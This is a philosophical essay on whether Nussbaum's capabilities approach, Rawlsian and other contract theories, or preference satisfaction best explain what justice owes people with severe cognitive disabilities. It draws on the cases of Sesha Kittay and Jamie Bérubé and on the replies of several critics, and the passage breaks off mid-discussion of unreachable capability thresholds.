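# Capabilities or preference satisfaction: what is owed to people with severe cognitive disabilities

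## The people concerned and the question in dispute

Theories of justice set out what the members of a society owe one another. The best-known ones were designed around adults who can say what they want, weigh one aim against another and keep an agreement. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities can do none of this, and philosophers disagree about what justice requires for them and how to tell whether their lives are going well. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, lectures she gave in 2002 and 2003, Martha Nussbaum argues that theories built on a contract among equals fail such people. She objects similarly to theories that measure success by satisfied preferences. She proposes that a just society would guarantee everyone a list of capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and to be certain things. She begins the lectures with two people, each the child of academics.

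Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, was in her late twenties when Nussbaum described her. She has cerebral palsy and a severe cognitive disability, and she does not walk, talk or read. Other people dress, wash and feed her, and when she is ill or has a seizure she cannot tell them where it hurts. She loves music and pretty dresses, hugs her parents, and responds with joy when people show her affection. *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, which Kittay wrote when Sesha was in her early thirties, adds that she enjoys water play and has few ways of refusing what others do to her. It also acknowledges that her carers cannot be sure which abstract ideas she grasps or how much of their speech she understands, and that they partly guess at what she feels. In the Blog of the APA's *APA Member Interview Eva Feder Kittay* (2020), Kittay wondered whether bringing Sesha, who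 will never read philosophy, into the field was her greatest accomplishment.

Jamie Bérubé, who has Down syndrome, was three when his father, the literary critic Michael Bérubé, described him. He had needed a feeding tube as a newborn. Now he was in an ordinary preschool class, had a sly sense of humour and could imitate a waiter bringing all his favourite foods. One therapist worked on the muscles of his tongue and another taught him sign language. Nussbaum expected him to hold a job and live partly on his own, but also wrote that he "may lack the capacity for forming a life plan".

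That guess now looks wrong. In 2016 the adult Jamie told Inside Higher Ed that he liked his father's second book about him and thought people worldwide should read it. He had wanted to be a marine biologist, then a marine biologist's helper, and in a landlocked university town had settled into cataloguing and tracking sales for Penn State Press. At 20 he asked to travel around New York City by himself, and he and his father worked up to it in stages. According to Beacon Press's page for the second book, *Life as Jamie Knows It*, his parents also came to accept that some parts of his story were his alone to share. Revising an ambition to fit what is available is a good part of what philosophers mean by having a plan of life. The dispute is mainly about adults in Sesha's position, who, unlike Jamie, cannot be asked what they prefer.

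### Who these people are, and how many

Clinicians use the term intellectual disability. *Intellectual Disability* (Sulkes 2026), an entry in the Merck Manual for doctors, defines it as markedly below-average intellectual functioning (often an IQ under 70 or 75) together with limits in everyday skills such as communication and self-care, both beginning before the age of 22. About one person in a hundred has it, and their abilities vary widely. Many people with mild or moderate disability support themselves and live independently. According to the Merck Manual's *Levels of Intellectual Disability*, people with severe disability may say a few words or talk about simple everyday events, have little grasp of numbers, time or money, and need support with most daily tasks. Those with profound disability communicate "mainly nonverbally", often also have sensory or physical impairments, and enjoy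 the company of people they know.

IQ bands make these levels look more precise than they are. Sulkes calls grading by IQ alone inadequate and adds a scale of support, running from occasional help to help with every daily activity. The World Health Organization's classification, as reproduced in CISMeF's *Disorder of intellectual development, severe*, separates severe from profound disability purely by everyday behaviour, because existing tests cannot reliably tell people apart at the very bottom of the range. Speech is also an unreliable measure. *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (National Academies, 2015) notes that people with severe disability often understand what others say while expressing little themselves. Being unable to state a preference is therefore different from being unable to form one. Two women could look much the same to a visitor but differ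 in this way. One may badly want to leave a noisy house and have no means of telling anyone. The other may like or dislike whatever is in front of her but have no view about where to live next year, because the question is beyond her.

In this dispute, a severe cognitive disability is a lasting impairment of understanding and reasoning that leaves a person dependent on others for most decisions. The most severe cases are called "profound", and people with profound disability usually do not speak. The available counts are rough. *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death among adults* (Yu, Sheehan and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.3 million people with intellectual disability in England, 977,000 of them adults, and puts severe and profound cases at about 5 per cent. That would be about 49,000 adults, perhaps fewer, since people in this group die younger.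 StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, divides the 5 per cent into 4 per cent severe and 1 per cent profound, which would mean roughly 10,000 adults in England with profound disability.

Swedish registers give a higher share. In *Elevated psychiatric and substance use disorders in people with intellectual disabilities*, 9.6 per cent of people with the diagnosis had a severe or profound disability, and more than a quarter were not listed under any of the reported levels. As a share of the whole population, though, the figures for the two countries are similar. Sweden's 3,742 severe and profound cases in a population of 3.97 million are about one person in a thousand, and 5 per cent of 1.3 million in a country of some 57 million is roughly the same rate. Nair, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Significant regional inequalities in the prevalence of intellectual disability*, estimate that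 107.6 million people worldwide had an intellectual disability in 2019. If the 5 per cent share applied everywhere, more than five million of them would have a severe or profound disability.

Some philosophers have a narrower group in mind. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan writes about human beings whose mental capacities and potential are, from birth, no higher than those of animals such as chimpanzees. Kittay has replied that she does not know what such a comparison means. McMahan answers by pointing to human development before and after birth. A newly conscious fetus has lower capacities than an adult chimpanzee in every respect he can think of, a child of a few years has higher ones, and the brain develops from one state to the other without sudden leaps. If its growth stopped on the way, the result would be a person with capacities broadly comparable to a chimpanzee's. This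 makes it hard to deny that such people could exist, but it gives no way to recognise one. McMahan also allows in a footnote that humans who appreciate music may fall outside his group if no animal shares that capacity, and Sesha may well fall outside it by that test.

McMahan also excludes anyone who once had higher capacities. This distinction matters to the whole dispute because a person's past can show what she would have wanted. The family of a woman with dementia knows what she believed and what she could not stand, and she may have left instructions. Sesha's family has no such earlier wishes to consult. The distinction does not quite match the medical one between conditions present at birth and conditions that come later, since, as StatPearls points out, meningitis, a head injury or malnutrition can cause intellectual disability in early childhood. A child who falls ill at two has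 acquired her impairment but has no earlier considered wishes, so for practical purposes "lifelong" has to include her.

Nussbaum stresses what the two groups share. Old people need washing, feeding and company much as Sesha does, and most people who live long enough will need such care for some time. She is right that both groups need care, but the evidence of what a person wants differs greatly between them.

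Much of this literature uses words that are now offensive. Nussbaum and Kittay both wrote "mental retardation", which Kittay has since described as "the term of art of the day". Tyrer (2023), in *Disorders of Intellectual Development*, calls the term stigmatised, and the World Health Organization has dropped it. McMahan coined "radically cognitively limited" to avoid words like "impaired" and "deficient", and admits his term is ugly.

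### Contract, preference, capability

Social contract theories hold that just principles are those that suitably placed parties would agree to. Nussbaum takes John Rawls's version most seriously. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". Each wants the best for herself, but none knows her race, sex, class or wealth, so none can tilt the rules in her own favour. They do know that their abilities lie within the normal range. Rawls leaves the care of people below that range to legislation passed after the principles are chosen, and Nussbaum argues that he had to do so as long as he pictured justice as a bargain for mutual advantage.

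A preference satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well, or that a policy is good, to the extent that people get what they prefer. It appeals largely because it leaves each person the judge of her own good. A stated preference is what someone says she wants, in words, signs or a questionnaire. A revealed preference is what her choices or behaviour show she favours, and an informed preference is what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. Sesha states no preferences, but her behaviour shows that she likes music and water, and no doubt much else that her carers have learned to notice. It is puzzling even to ask what she would want if she reasoned well, because a woman who could reason well about her own future would be so unlike Sesha. And where people can speak for themselves, poor options may have shaped what they say they want.

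The economist Amartya Sen founded the capabilities approach, and Nussbaum developed her own version of it. The approach distinguishes a functioning, which is something a person does or is, from a capability, which is the real opportunity to achieve it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* retells Sen's example of two people who go hungry, one because she is poor and the other because she is fasting. Their functioning is the same, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum goes further than Sen by naming ten central capabilities and a threshold level of each that institutions must secure for every citizen. She gives people's actual desires only a supporting role in justifying the list, because she thinks many desires are mistaken or ill-informed. That makes the approach promising for someone who cannot report her desires. But a capability is an opportunity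 that a person may decline, and it is unclear what declining would mean for someone who cannot understand the choice.

### A good life and a just claim

At 32 Sesha moved into one of a cluster of small homes for people with multiple disabilities. The agency's director walked in as a carer was wheeling her from the bathroom to her bedroom, near the public part of the house. Although a towel covered Sesha completely, the director was dismayed. The director considered the trip down the corridor an offence to Sesha's dignity and insisted that staff convert an equipment room further back in the house into a bedroom for her. Kittay admired this but was puzzled by it, since Sesha may have felt no slight. Kittay imagines a counterpart, Abby, who has no cognitive disability, and finds that even Abby might not have minded, depending on how much she valued her modesty and whether she had chosen to live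 in a mixed house.

What makes someone's life go well and what others owe her as a matter of justice are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. If Sesha noticed nothing, the new room may not have made her life better, at least on any view that ties a good life to what a person feels or wants, but the agency may still have owed it to her. Conversely, a man in pain that no treatment relieves may have a bad life even though everyone around him has done all that justice requires. Nussbaum also counts caregivers, who are mostly women and often unpaid, among those with claims of justice, and their well-being is easy to overlook when the discussion is only about Sesha's.

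The three approaches therefore do not all answer the same question. Contract theories, in the form that concerns Nussbaum, are about justice, and she presents her own view as "a political doctrine about basic entitlements", a minimum that leaves most of the good life undescribed. Preference satisfaction is primarily an account of well-being, and becomes an account of justice only if one adds the premise that satisfying preferences is what people owe one another. One could consistently hold that Sesha's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she likes, and that her society owes her many things she has never shown any sign of wanting.

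Kittay and McMahan disagree about well-being. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, an episode of the podcast Careful Thinking, Kittay said of Sesha, "She has a good life because she can find joy." McMahan thinks that a life that cannot include deep mutual understanding, difficult achievement or knowledge is substantially less good than an ordinary one, however contented, and observes that most of us would refuse to trade places. That refusal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people refusing would be giving something up, while someone with a lifelong disability has given up nothing. Even if McMahan is right about well-being, it would take a further argument to show that people with such lives have weaker claims on others. He does go on to question whether they share other people's moral status and fall under the same principles of justice. But a reader could accept his view of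 well-being and conclude instead that people with fewer goods open to them have a stronger claim to help in reaching the ones they can.

Some claims about what these people are owed look secure whichever view is right. Yu and colleagues examined the deaths of 1,301 adults with severe or profound intellectual disability in England between 2021 and 2023. Their median age at death was 57.9, against 81.9 in the general adult population, though the figures cover only people who died and so do not measure the risk to those still living. The researchers classed 39.5 per cent of the deaths as avoidable, meaning that they came before the age of 75 and from causes that prevention or timely treatment can avert. The treatable causes include pneumonia and epilepsy. We can think that somebody owed these people treatment without deciding how good their lives were or how contented they felt.

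## Nussbaum's argument against social contract theories, and the replies

A theory of justice can condemn a preventable death from pneumonia for the wrong reason. Nussbaum objects that because Rawls postpones the question of what is owed to people like Sesha, what Sesha receives depends on the goodwill of people who have already agreed terms among themselves. She thinks no small change to his theory would fix this. She does not accuse him of indifference to such needs, which he called "a pressing practical question". She also calls his theory the strongest we have, and concludes only that philosophers should keep working on alternatives.

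### The argument

People make contracts because each expects to do better with the agreement than without it. Social contract theorists apply this idea to a whole society, whose members cooperate because they each benefit. Nussbaum finds the same idea even in Rawls, since each party in his "original position", the imagined meeting behind the veil of ignorance, still chooses to advance her own interests.

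Rawls follows David Hume, who thought that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce and people are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so that nobody can dominate the rest. Philosophers call these conditions the circumstances of justice. A social contract depends on them because people have no reason to make an agreement if they can take what they want by force, or if the other party has nothing to offer.

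Rawls then assumes that all citizens are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". In this idealised society, nobody is ever too ill or impaired to do her part, and nobody has needs that are unusually expensive to meet. Citizens also have two moral powers, which Wong sets out in Rawls's terms in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*. A sense of justice is the capacity to understand, apply and act on shared principles of fair cooperation. A conception of the good is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue an idea of one's own advantage. Anyone who has both powers to a minimum degree is a full and equal member, and having them to a higher degree brings no additional benefit.

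Sesha meets none of these conditions. She will never repay in work what her care costs, and Nussbaum says that Sesha lacks the two moral powers. Nussbaum counts Sesha's affection for her carers as reciprocity, but reciprocity in Rawls's sense requires moral reasoning. Sesha's needs therefore come up only at the legislative stage, when lawmakers know how common such misfortunes are and can weigh the cost of treating them against other government spending. Nussbaum concludes that whatever Sesha then gets is in effect charity, since the parties who chose the basic principles had no reason to include her.

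That last step is argued less fully than the others. A law passed at the legislative stage can create rights that courts will enforce, and Nussbaum herself, in a footnote, is content to leave wheelchair ramps and special-education statutes to that stage. But she wants the parties to recognize from the start that citizens have such needs, and to commit to meeting them. The order matters because Rawls describes the first agreement as final. If the parties have imagined a society in which nobody needs care, later lawmakers can provide it only as far as the principles already chosen allow.

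Rawls acknowledged the difficulty in *Political Liberalism*, where he listed four hard problems for his theory: future generations, justice between countries, what we owe to animals and the rest of nature, and what we owe to people who cannot cooperate fully because of illness or disability. He thought he could extend the theory to future generations and to other countries. On animals and disability he wrote that it "may fail". He suggested that political justice might not cover everything, or that his theory might be wrong for these cases. Wong quotes a third possibility Rawls raised, which Nussbaum leaves out, that "we simply lack the ingenuity" to see how to extend the theory. Nussbaum thinks the theory is wrong for these cases, while most of her critics have tried to extend it.

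David Gauthier is much harsher. His *Morals by Agreement* derives morality from self-interest alone, with no veil of ignorance. He observes that medicine now allows an ever larger transfer of benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being. Such people, he writes, are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". He says old people have earned their care through earlier work, but the "handicapped" have not. He calls talk of enabling them to live productive lives a euphemism when the services cost more than anything they could produce. Nussbaum hardly needs to refute him, since he accepts the conclusion she wants to draw. Anyone who believes that Sesha has a right to treatment must reject his theory or add something to it. It remains an open question whether the same is true of Rawls's theory.

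### Widening the veil

Nussbaum asks why the parties should know that their abilities are normal when they do not know their race or sex. She asks this first about physical disability, because blind people and wheelchair users plainly have both moral powers. Much of what keeps them out of work is other people's doing. Architects routinely allow for the limits of an average body, which is why nobody builds staircases for the giants in *Gulliver's Travels*, but they do not make the same allowance for people whose limits are unusual.

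Nussbaum thinks Rawls still had reasons to refuse. He identifies the worst off by income and wealth alone, and he needs some such simple measure for his difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. If the state of people's bodies counts too, two people with equal incomes may be unequally well off, and it becomes much harder to say who is worst off. Rebuilding public space for rare impairments also usually costs more than it returns in extra production, and some people could do little paid work however well designed the buildings were. Rawls could answer that inclusion and respect are benefits of cooperation too. Nussbaum would like him to, but she thinks that parties who valued other people's inclusion would no longer be making a contract for mutual advantage.

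Insurance seems to avoid this problem because it appeals only to self-interest. Anyone may be disabled by an accident, so prudent parties would provide for it. Even Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who opposes disability discrimination laws, grants that this argument has force. Nussbaum replies that insurance brings back the difficulty of measuring who is worst off. It also leaves no clear stopping point, since someone paralysed at twenty may live with a disability for longer than many people with lifelong disabilities live. Whether cover is worth its price depends on probabilities, costs and likely output, which change over time, so Rawls has a reason to leave the decision to legislators.

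Insurance has a more basic limitation in Sesha's case. A woman can want protection against a future head injury, but she already knows that she was not born without the ability to reason. Self-interest would give her a reason to insure against that condition only if the veil hid from each party whether the citizen she speaks for can reason at all.

### Trustees, care and capabilities

T. M. Scanlon's theory of morality also rests on agreement, but it does not rely on Hume's circumstances or on mutual advantage. He suggests two ways to account for people who cannot take part in the agreement. The parties could act as trustees for them, or philosophers could accept that agreement explains only part of morality. Nussbaum says her criticisms of Rawls do not apply to Scanlon's own theory, but she asks whether Rawls could use Scanlon's suggestions to answer them.

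Nussbaum answers that trustees would slight the dignity of the people they spoke for. Sesha would be included in the agreement only because some contracting party happened to care about her, when she ought to count as an end in herself. Silvers and Francis, whose own proposal is discussed below, have a related worry that trustees would also be bargaining for themselves. Without an independent account of Sesha's interests, nobody could tell whether they had settled for too little on her behalf.

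Hartley, a contractualist philosopher, has nonetheless defended a version of the trustee proposal, and Nussbaum's objection to it is weaker than it looks. Rawls's parties already act as trustees for future generations, as Nussbaum mentions in passing, and nobody infers that future people matter only because someone alive today is fond of them. The parties in the original position also represent every other citizen, so if being represented lowers Sesha's standing, it is hard to see why it does not lower everyone's. Nussbaum's objection does hold against trustees who speak for Sesha out of personal attachment, because a woman with profound disabilities and no living relatives would have no one to speak for her. But Rawls could assign trustees by rule, as courts do.

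Scanlon's alternative is to admit that the contract provides only part of the account. Nussbaum thinks this works for ethics but not for politics, because a theory of society's basic structure cannot settle some principles now and promise others later on a different basis. She adds that the principles settled first would be misdirected, because people who imagine themselves as never dependent will draw up the wrong list of what citizens need.

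Kittay proposed adding care during periods of dependency to Rawls's list of primary goods. These are things he expects every citizen to want, including rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Nussbaum agrees that every real society must distribute care fairly but denies that Rawls can simply add it, because the list records the needs of fully cooperating citizens with both moral powers. Her reply depends on the assumption of full cooperation. But people with both moral powers were once infants and will probably become frail, as Nussbaum herself discusses at length. If Rawls's citizens have ordinary human lives, care belongs on the list because all of them need it at some point.

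Sen's more radical proposal is to replace Rawls's list of goods with a list of capabilities. A woman may have a good income but be unable to advance at work because she looks after someone at home, and a measure of what she can do would show this. Nussbaum likes the proposal but says Rawls was wiser than Sen in seeing that Rawls's theory could not accommodate it. The difference principle requires a single ranking of who is worst off, and different capabilities yield different rankings.

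Yet Nussbaum has earlier conceded that a contract theory does not need the difference principle. The parties might choose a generous social minimum instead, and then they would not need to rank anyone. Cynthia Stark develops a similar idea in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* (2007). She would drop the assumption that everyone can cooperate fully at the constitutional stage, where the parties decide on a minimum that everyone must have. Knowing that they might turn out to be unable to cooperate fully, the parties would choose a high and comprehensive minimum. The constitution would then protect this guarantee from annual budget decisions, which answers much of Nussbaum's worry about postponement. Stark's proposal does not explain why people who could never cooperate were among those the parties represented.

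### Does a contract have to be a bargain?

Some of Nussbaum's critics think she has misread Rawls. In a 2003 reply to her, Andrews Reath denied that justice as fairness, Rawls's name for his theory, is a bargaining theory or that mutual advantage motivates the agreement. Samuel Freeman, another interpreter of Rawls, denies that the theory excludes people with cognitive disabilities. Nussbaum's reading has some support, since Rawls adopts Hume's circumstances of justice and describes society as a venture for mutual advantage. But the veil of ignorance leaves the parties no basis for bargaining in the usual sense, and its purpose is moral, to stop people gaining from luck.

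Richardson (2006), in *Rawlsian social-contract theory and the severely disabled*, sets aside the dispute over Rawls's texts and tries to apply the theory. He describes the initial choice in three different ways, each covering people at every level of disability, and derives a set of principles from each. One set is a simple extension of Rawls's own principles, another comes very close to Nussbaum's, and the third is a hybrid. He admits that this departs from Rawls's intentions but argues that reciprocity, the most likely obstacle, is not independently essential to Rawls's mature theory, though it was central to his thinking in the 1950s.

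Richardson's result counts heavily against the claim that contract theories *cannot* include people like Sesha. It also shows that little follows from the device alone. If one description of the choice yields Rawls's principles and another yields something like Nussbaum's, most of the argument will be about which description is right.

Silvers and Francis (2005) propose a more thorough revision in *Justice through Trust*. They trace the picture of contracting as a hard bargain to nineteenth-century law, which came to require that each side give the other something in exchange. Under the older, looser understanding, people could bind themselves for other reasons. They also dispute Nussbaum's claim that the early contract theorists wrote in societies that did not include disabled people. Their counterexample is Samuel Johnson, who was blind in one eye and deaf in one ear, had a palsy and was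 sometimes too depressed to leave his bed, but whose contemporaries thought him brilliant and a little odd. The example is a good one for physical impairment, but it doesn't extend to Sesha, who could not have won people over with intellectual work such as Johnson's dictionary.

Their main proposal does try to include Sesha. People who cannot bargain can still trust, which means letting someone else have power over what they care about, confident that she will not abuse it. A society runs more smoothly, and spends less on enforcement, when its members trust one another. The best evidence of a person's reliability is how she treats people who can neither reward nor punish her. Someone who sees a carer honour Sesha's trust learns something about the carer that no business deal would show. In this way Sesha contributes to the climate of trust in which everyone else cooperates, even though she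 does not directly return anyone's help.

Silvers and Francis apply the idea to the sheltered workshops that once employed blind people to make brooms for much less than the normal wage. Congress had not extended the minimum wage to these workers, and the National Labor Relations Board declined jurisdiction over their workplaces. On a trust theory, the arrangement was unjust because the workers had no good reason to rely on it, and because employers learned from it that promises to disabled workers mattered less.

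Beaudry, in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, considers this the best case that a theory based on mutual benefit can make, and finds two kinds of trust in it. Strangers doing business need only be able to predict each other, in the same sense that he can trust somebody to take a purse left on a busy metro platform. Sesha needs a carer who has her interests at heart. A society could be very predictable but have little of this goodwill. If its members reliably kept their word to workers and taxpayers, and had openly promised Sesha nothing, they would betray no one's trust by neglecting her. To rule that out, Silvers and Francis have to assume that people already owe her a promise.

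In *Disability and the Social Contract*, Silvers and Stein review *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the book that grew out of Nussbaum's lectures. They bring out what may be her most useful distinction, between the people who choose the principles of justice and the people those principles protect. Contract theorists tend to treat these as a single group, so anyone unable to choose also loses protection. But accepting that only people who reason can choose the principles doesn't require accepting that the principles protect only those people.

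Silvers and Stein also doubt that Nussbaum does enough to secure participation, and they fear that fixed thresholds may stigmatise people who cannot reach them. Officials could defend a separate institution as the kindest way to spare its residents humiliation. But people who never meet the residents may find it harder to think of them as human, and so be slower to protect them. Contract theory has an advantage here, whatever its faults, because it starts from the idea that members of a society should have a part in it.

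### Potential members

Wong makes the boldest attempt to keep Rawls's own conditions. She points out that he requires only the *capacity* for the two moral powers, developed or not, which is how he includes infants. She then distinguishes actual from merely potential cognitive functioning and observes that everyone begins life with only the potential. Most people develop actual functioning, and many later return to having only the potential through accident or age. Since no one behind the veil of ignorance can count on keeping actual functioning, she argues that it would be irrational for self-interested parties to choose principles that exclude people who have only the potential.

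A Principle of Need follows, which ranks ahead of Rawls's other principles. It requires society to give everyone access to whatever they need to develop the capacities to understand and exercise their rights. Wong acknowledges that this could demand unlimited resources for people who will never develop those capacities. She replies that many of these resources can be shared without being used up. A classroom redesigned for pupils with cognitive disabilities, for example, may also be calmer and clearer for the other pupils. She accepts that justice may still be shockingly expensive, but says it comes before efficiency.

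The argument works well for Jamie, as it would have when he was a newborn whose prospects no one could judge. Wong recalls that forty years before she wrote, doctors predicted that babies with Down syndrome would never learn to walk or talk. She is right to be suspicious of such predictions. But one of her examples is a man once labelled profoundly retarded who produced college-level papers through facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the person's hand or arm while he types. Controlled tests have repeatedly found that the words come from the helper.

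The argument fits Sesha, already a grown woman, much less well. Wong would keep her within the scope of justice by treating her as though she might one day reason about principles, and believes that this shows respect. This is an odd kind of respect, because nobody who knows her expects that future. Wong's account also gives her the wrong things. It counts food and shelter as basic needs, but beyond those the Principle of Need supports her claim to whatever would help her become a reasoner. Music would qualify if it trained her mind, but not because she loves it. The argument from self-interest does not quite apply to her either, since it depends on the concerns of people who can reason now and fear that they may stop.

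### Beaudry's verdict

Beaudry examines many such repairs and finds that most of them work for people with milder disabilities. He thinks that for people with the most severe disabilities, they either fail or succeed only by making the person's standing derivative or contingent. Contractors might value Sesha because her care creates jobs, because it drives medical progress, or because she reminds them of their own frailty. Each of these reasons would disappear if something else served the same purpose equally well. In *The Disabled Contract*, the book-length version of his argument, Beaudry requires a "robust" status, meaning as much moral and political consideration as other citizens receive, and more than charity.

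Adam Cureton suggests asking the parties to choose principles for a society that also includes people with severe cognitive impairments, and Stark's social minimum assumes something similar. Beaudry replies that a contract theory allows such moves but doesn't require them, and that Cureton and Stark make them mainly because they already believe that Sesha belongs to the community. He would keep the contract as a narrow theory of dealings between people who can deal with one another, and add duties of care and trusteeship alongside it.

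The word "derivative" combines two complaints. If Sesha's standing depends on whether a contractor happens to love her or profit from her, it is insecure, and Beaudry is right to reject any theory with that result. But her standing may instead depend on a moral judgment that the contract does not itself produce. That complaint is much milder, and it applies to everyone. As Beaudry notes, the veil hides skin colour because Rawls judged, before any contract, that skin colour should not affect anyone's share. Someone who adds cognitive ability to the list of hidden facts is making the same kind of judgment, and can be right or wrong about it in the same way.

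### What reasoning people are owed

Stark (2009), in *Respecting Human Dignity*, focuses on the people whom social contract theories already include, rather than those Nussbaum wants to add. Stark argues that adults who can act for reasons have a dignity that rests partly on this ability, as Nussbaum agrees, and that forcing them to act against their own reasons harms them. Because a state ultimately relies on force, its principles are just only if it can justify them to everyone under them who can understand a justification. The contract is meant to provide this justification. Its principles are the ones people would accept if they were reasonable, informed and unable to rig the outcome, so each of them has a reason to comply.

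Stark asks what justifies the principles of justice once Nussbaum gives up the social contract. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes practical reason and gives it special weight. Stark grants this but holds that it is not enough for the principles to protect people's reason, since a well-meaning ruler could decree freedom of thought without giving her subjects any reason to accept her decrees. Nussbaum defends the list mainly by arguing that it fits firm intuitions about human dignity, and secondarily by appealing to what people from many cultures say they want once the influence of bad circumstances is screened out. In Stark's view, neither defense shows each citizen that she has reason to accept the list.

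Nussbaum answers that the list could win an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on political principles among people with different religions and philosophies, each of whom supports the principles from within their own outlook. Stark has two objections. The first is that Rawls's consensus covers the ideas and method behind the principles as well as the principles themselves, so there must already be a justification for people to converge on. If a Catholic and an atheist could both live with the list, it might last in a society containing both of them, but their agreement would not supply the missing justification.

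Her other objection is that Nussbaum's argument against the contract also applies to Nussbaum's own theory. The people who form an overlapping consensus are reasonable in Rawls's sense, committed to fair cooperation and aware that others may honestly disagree. Sesha is not one of them, so the consensus leaves her out just as the contract did. Nussbaum might say that real citizens, unlike Rawls's self-interested parties, care about others and can endorse her list of capabilities on Sesha's behalf. But then they are acting as Sesha's trustees, and Nussbaum has said that trustees demote the people they speak for. Silvers and Stein, summarising Nussbaum's theory with approval, describe society as a trustee for its members.

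Nussbaum has a fair reply to the point about trustees. For Rawls, principles are just because the parties would choose them, so a person who is not among the parties has no claim unless one of them makes it for her. Nussbaum starts from each person's entitlement and turns to the consensus afterwards, so Sesha would still have her claim if no consensus formed. But if the consensus plays no part in making the list just, it cannot also justify the list to people who can reason, and Stark's first objection remains unanswered.

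Nussbaum would do better to rest her justification on her arguments than on a consensus. She presents a view of human dignity, compares it with rival views and invites readers to check it against their own firmest judgments. Rawls does much the same at an earlier stage. As Stark explains, he defends his description of the original position by asking whether the principles it yields match our considered judgments. Using a contract procedure to derive principles helps when people are tempted to favour themselves, but it still relies on those judgments. Stark shows that a consensus cannot provide the justification Nussbaum wants, but she gives less reason to think that only something like a contract can. Stark also agrees that people with severe cognitive disabilities have a worth whose source is not rational agency, so her argument does not count against Sesha's claims.

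### Which premises survive

Nussbaum's objections to mutual advantage and rough equality defeat Gauthier's theory, because he accepts both assumptions. Whether Rawls does is open to dispute, and Richardson's versions of the theory suggest that Rawls's followers could give them up. Rawls certainly assumes that citizens are fully cooperating, but Stark's account of the social minimum shows that a contract theorist can drop this assumption at the stage where it does the most damage. Dropping it also mostly removes the need to postpone the question of severe disability to the legislative stage.

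The two moral powers are harder to remove from contract theory, because only people who can agree can make an agreement. Wong's appeal to potential merely extends this requirement to people who will never meet it. Nussbaum was right to attack the inference that principles chosen by people who can reason protect only such people. Contract theorists can reject it too, if they say openly that Sesha counts and that the contract is not their reason for saying so.

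They would then have to decide what to secure for Sesha, and here Nussbaum's charge of misdirection still holds. Rawls's primary goods suit people who have aims and need means to pursue them. Freedom of conscience is of little use to someone with no creed, and Sesha cannot spend an income. A trustee who asked in good faith for her share of these goods might get her almost nothing she could use. To do better, the trustee would need to know what is good for her, even though she has no conception of the good.

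## Capabilities, thresholds and the human standard

Nussbaum means her list of capabilities to settle what such a trustee should ask for. It builds on Sen's objection to Rawls, who compares people by income and wealth. Income does not show how much people's bodily needs differ. Pregnant women need more food than other women, children need more protein than adults, and the very old need more care than most people. Nussbaum stresses that such differences are part of everybody's life, so a theory of justice cannot treat them as a problem peculiar to disability. Sesha's case is only more extreme. An income that would keep another woman her age in comfort might not even pay the people who dress and feed her.

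### Ten capabilities and a minimum for each

In the version that she printed with her lectures, the ten capabilities are, in brief:

1. Life: living out a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and opportunities for sexual satisfaction and reproductive choice.
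4. Senses, imagination and thought: using all three with the help of a decent education, free expression and worship, and enjoying pleasant experiences.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling gratitude and justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and thinking critically about how to plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and imagining their situation, and having the standing of an equal whom others do not humiliate.
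8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms.

Nussbaum deliberately leaves care off her list of capabilities as a separate item, because good care for someone like Sesha supports everything on the list, including her health, attachments and play.

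Write c_i for a person's level of capability i, and t_i for the threshold that justice sets for it. Person p then has what justice guarantees only if

c_i(p) ≥ t_i for every i from 1 to 10.

The condition is "only if" because Nussbaum offers the list as a minimum and leaves open what else justice requires. "For every i" means that a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose each threshold is 5 on an invented scale. Someone who scores 5 on all ten capabilities passes with a total of 50, while someone who scores 9 on nine of them and 3 on bodily health fails with a total of 84. A government that looked only at totals would prefer the second life, despite its poor health.

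Sometimes a government can protect one capability only by letting people fall short in another. Nussbaum sees such a conflict as a sign that society has gone wrong, and calls for long-term planning to remove it. This is a sensible answer for a mother who has to choose between her job and caring for her disabled son, since better services would let her keep the job while he is well cared for. But it does not help when the obstacle is the person's own impairment.

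Sesha can have much of what is on the list. She has play, pleasure and attachments, and Kittay mentions fine food, the scent of flowers and birdsong among the things she can enjoy. But Kittay also says that Sesha cannot take part in politics, marry and have children, read a book or engage in moral reasoning, so several items are at least partly out of her reach. Practical reason is the clearest case, because nobody expects her ever to form a conception of the good, let alone examine it critically.

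### When a threshold is out of reach

Suppose that Sesha will stay below the threshold for the sixth capability on the list, whatever anyone does. A defender of the list can leave the threshold unmet, lower it for her, secure a functioning for her instead of the capability, or let a guardian exercise the capability on her behalf.

Leaving the demand unmet is the simplest course and in one way the most honest, but Nussbaum calls a failure to secure the capabilities a particularly grave violation of basic justice. On that view, every society that includes someone like Sesha commits such a violation, however well it treats her. The condition on c_6 also fails to distinguish good treatment from terrible treatment. The director who had Sesha's bedroom moved told Kittay that she had been remembering a state institution where she worked around 1960. Staff there marched ten or twelve naked men at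 a time through the dormitory and hosed them down. Many of those men presumably fell below t_6, as Sesha does. They also fell below the threshold for not being humiliated, and probably below several others, so the full list does distinguish the two places. But it does not settle how much effort a society should keep putting into c_6. If a society must do whatever would narrow the gap, money that would otherwise pay for Sesha's music or give her carers a decent wage could go to tiny gains in her reasoning.

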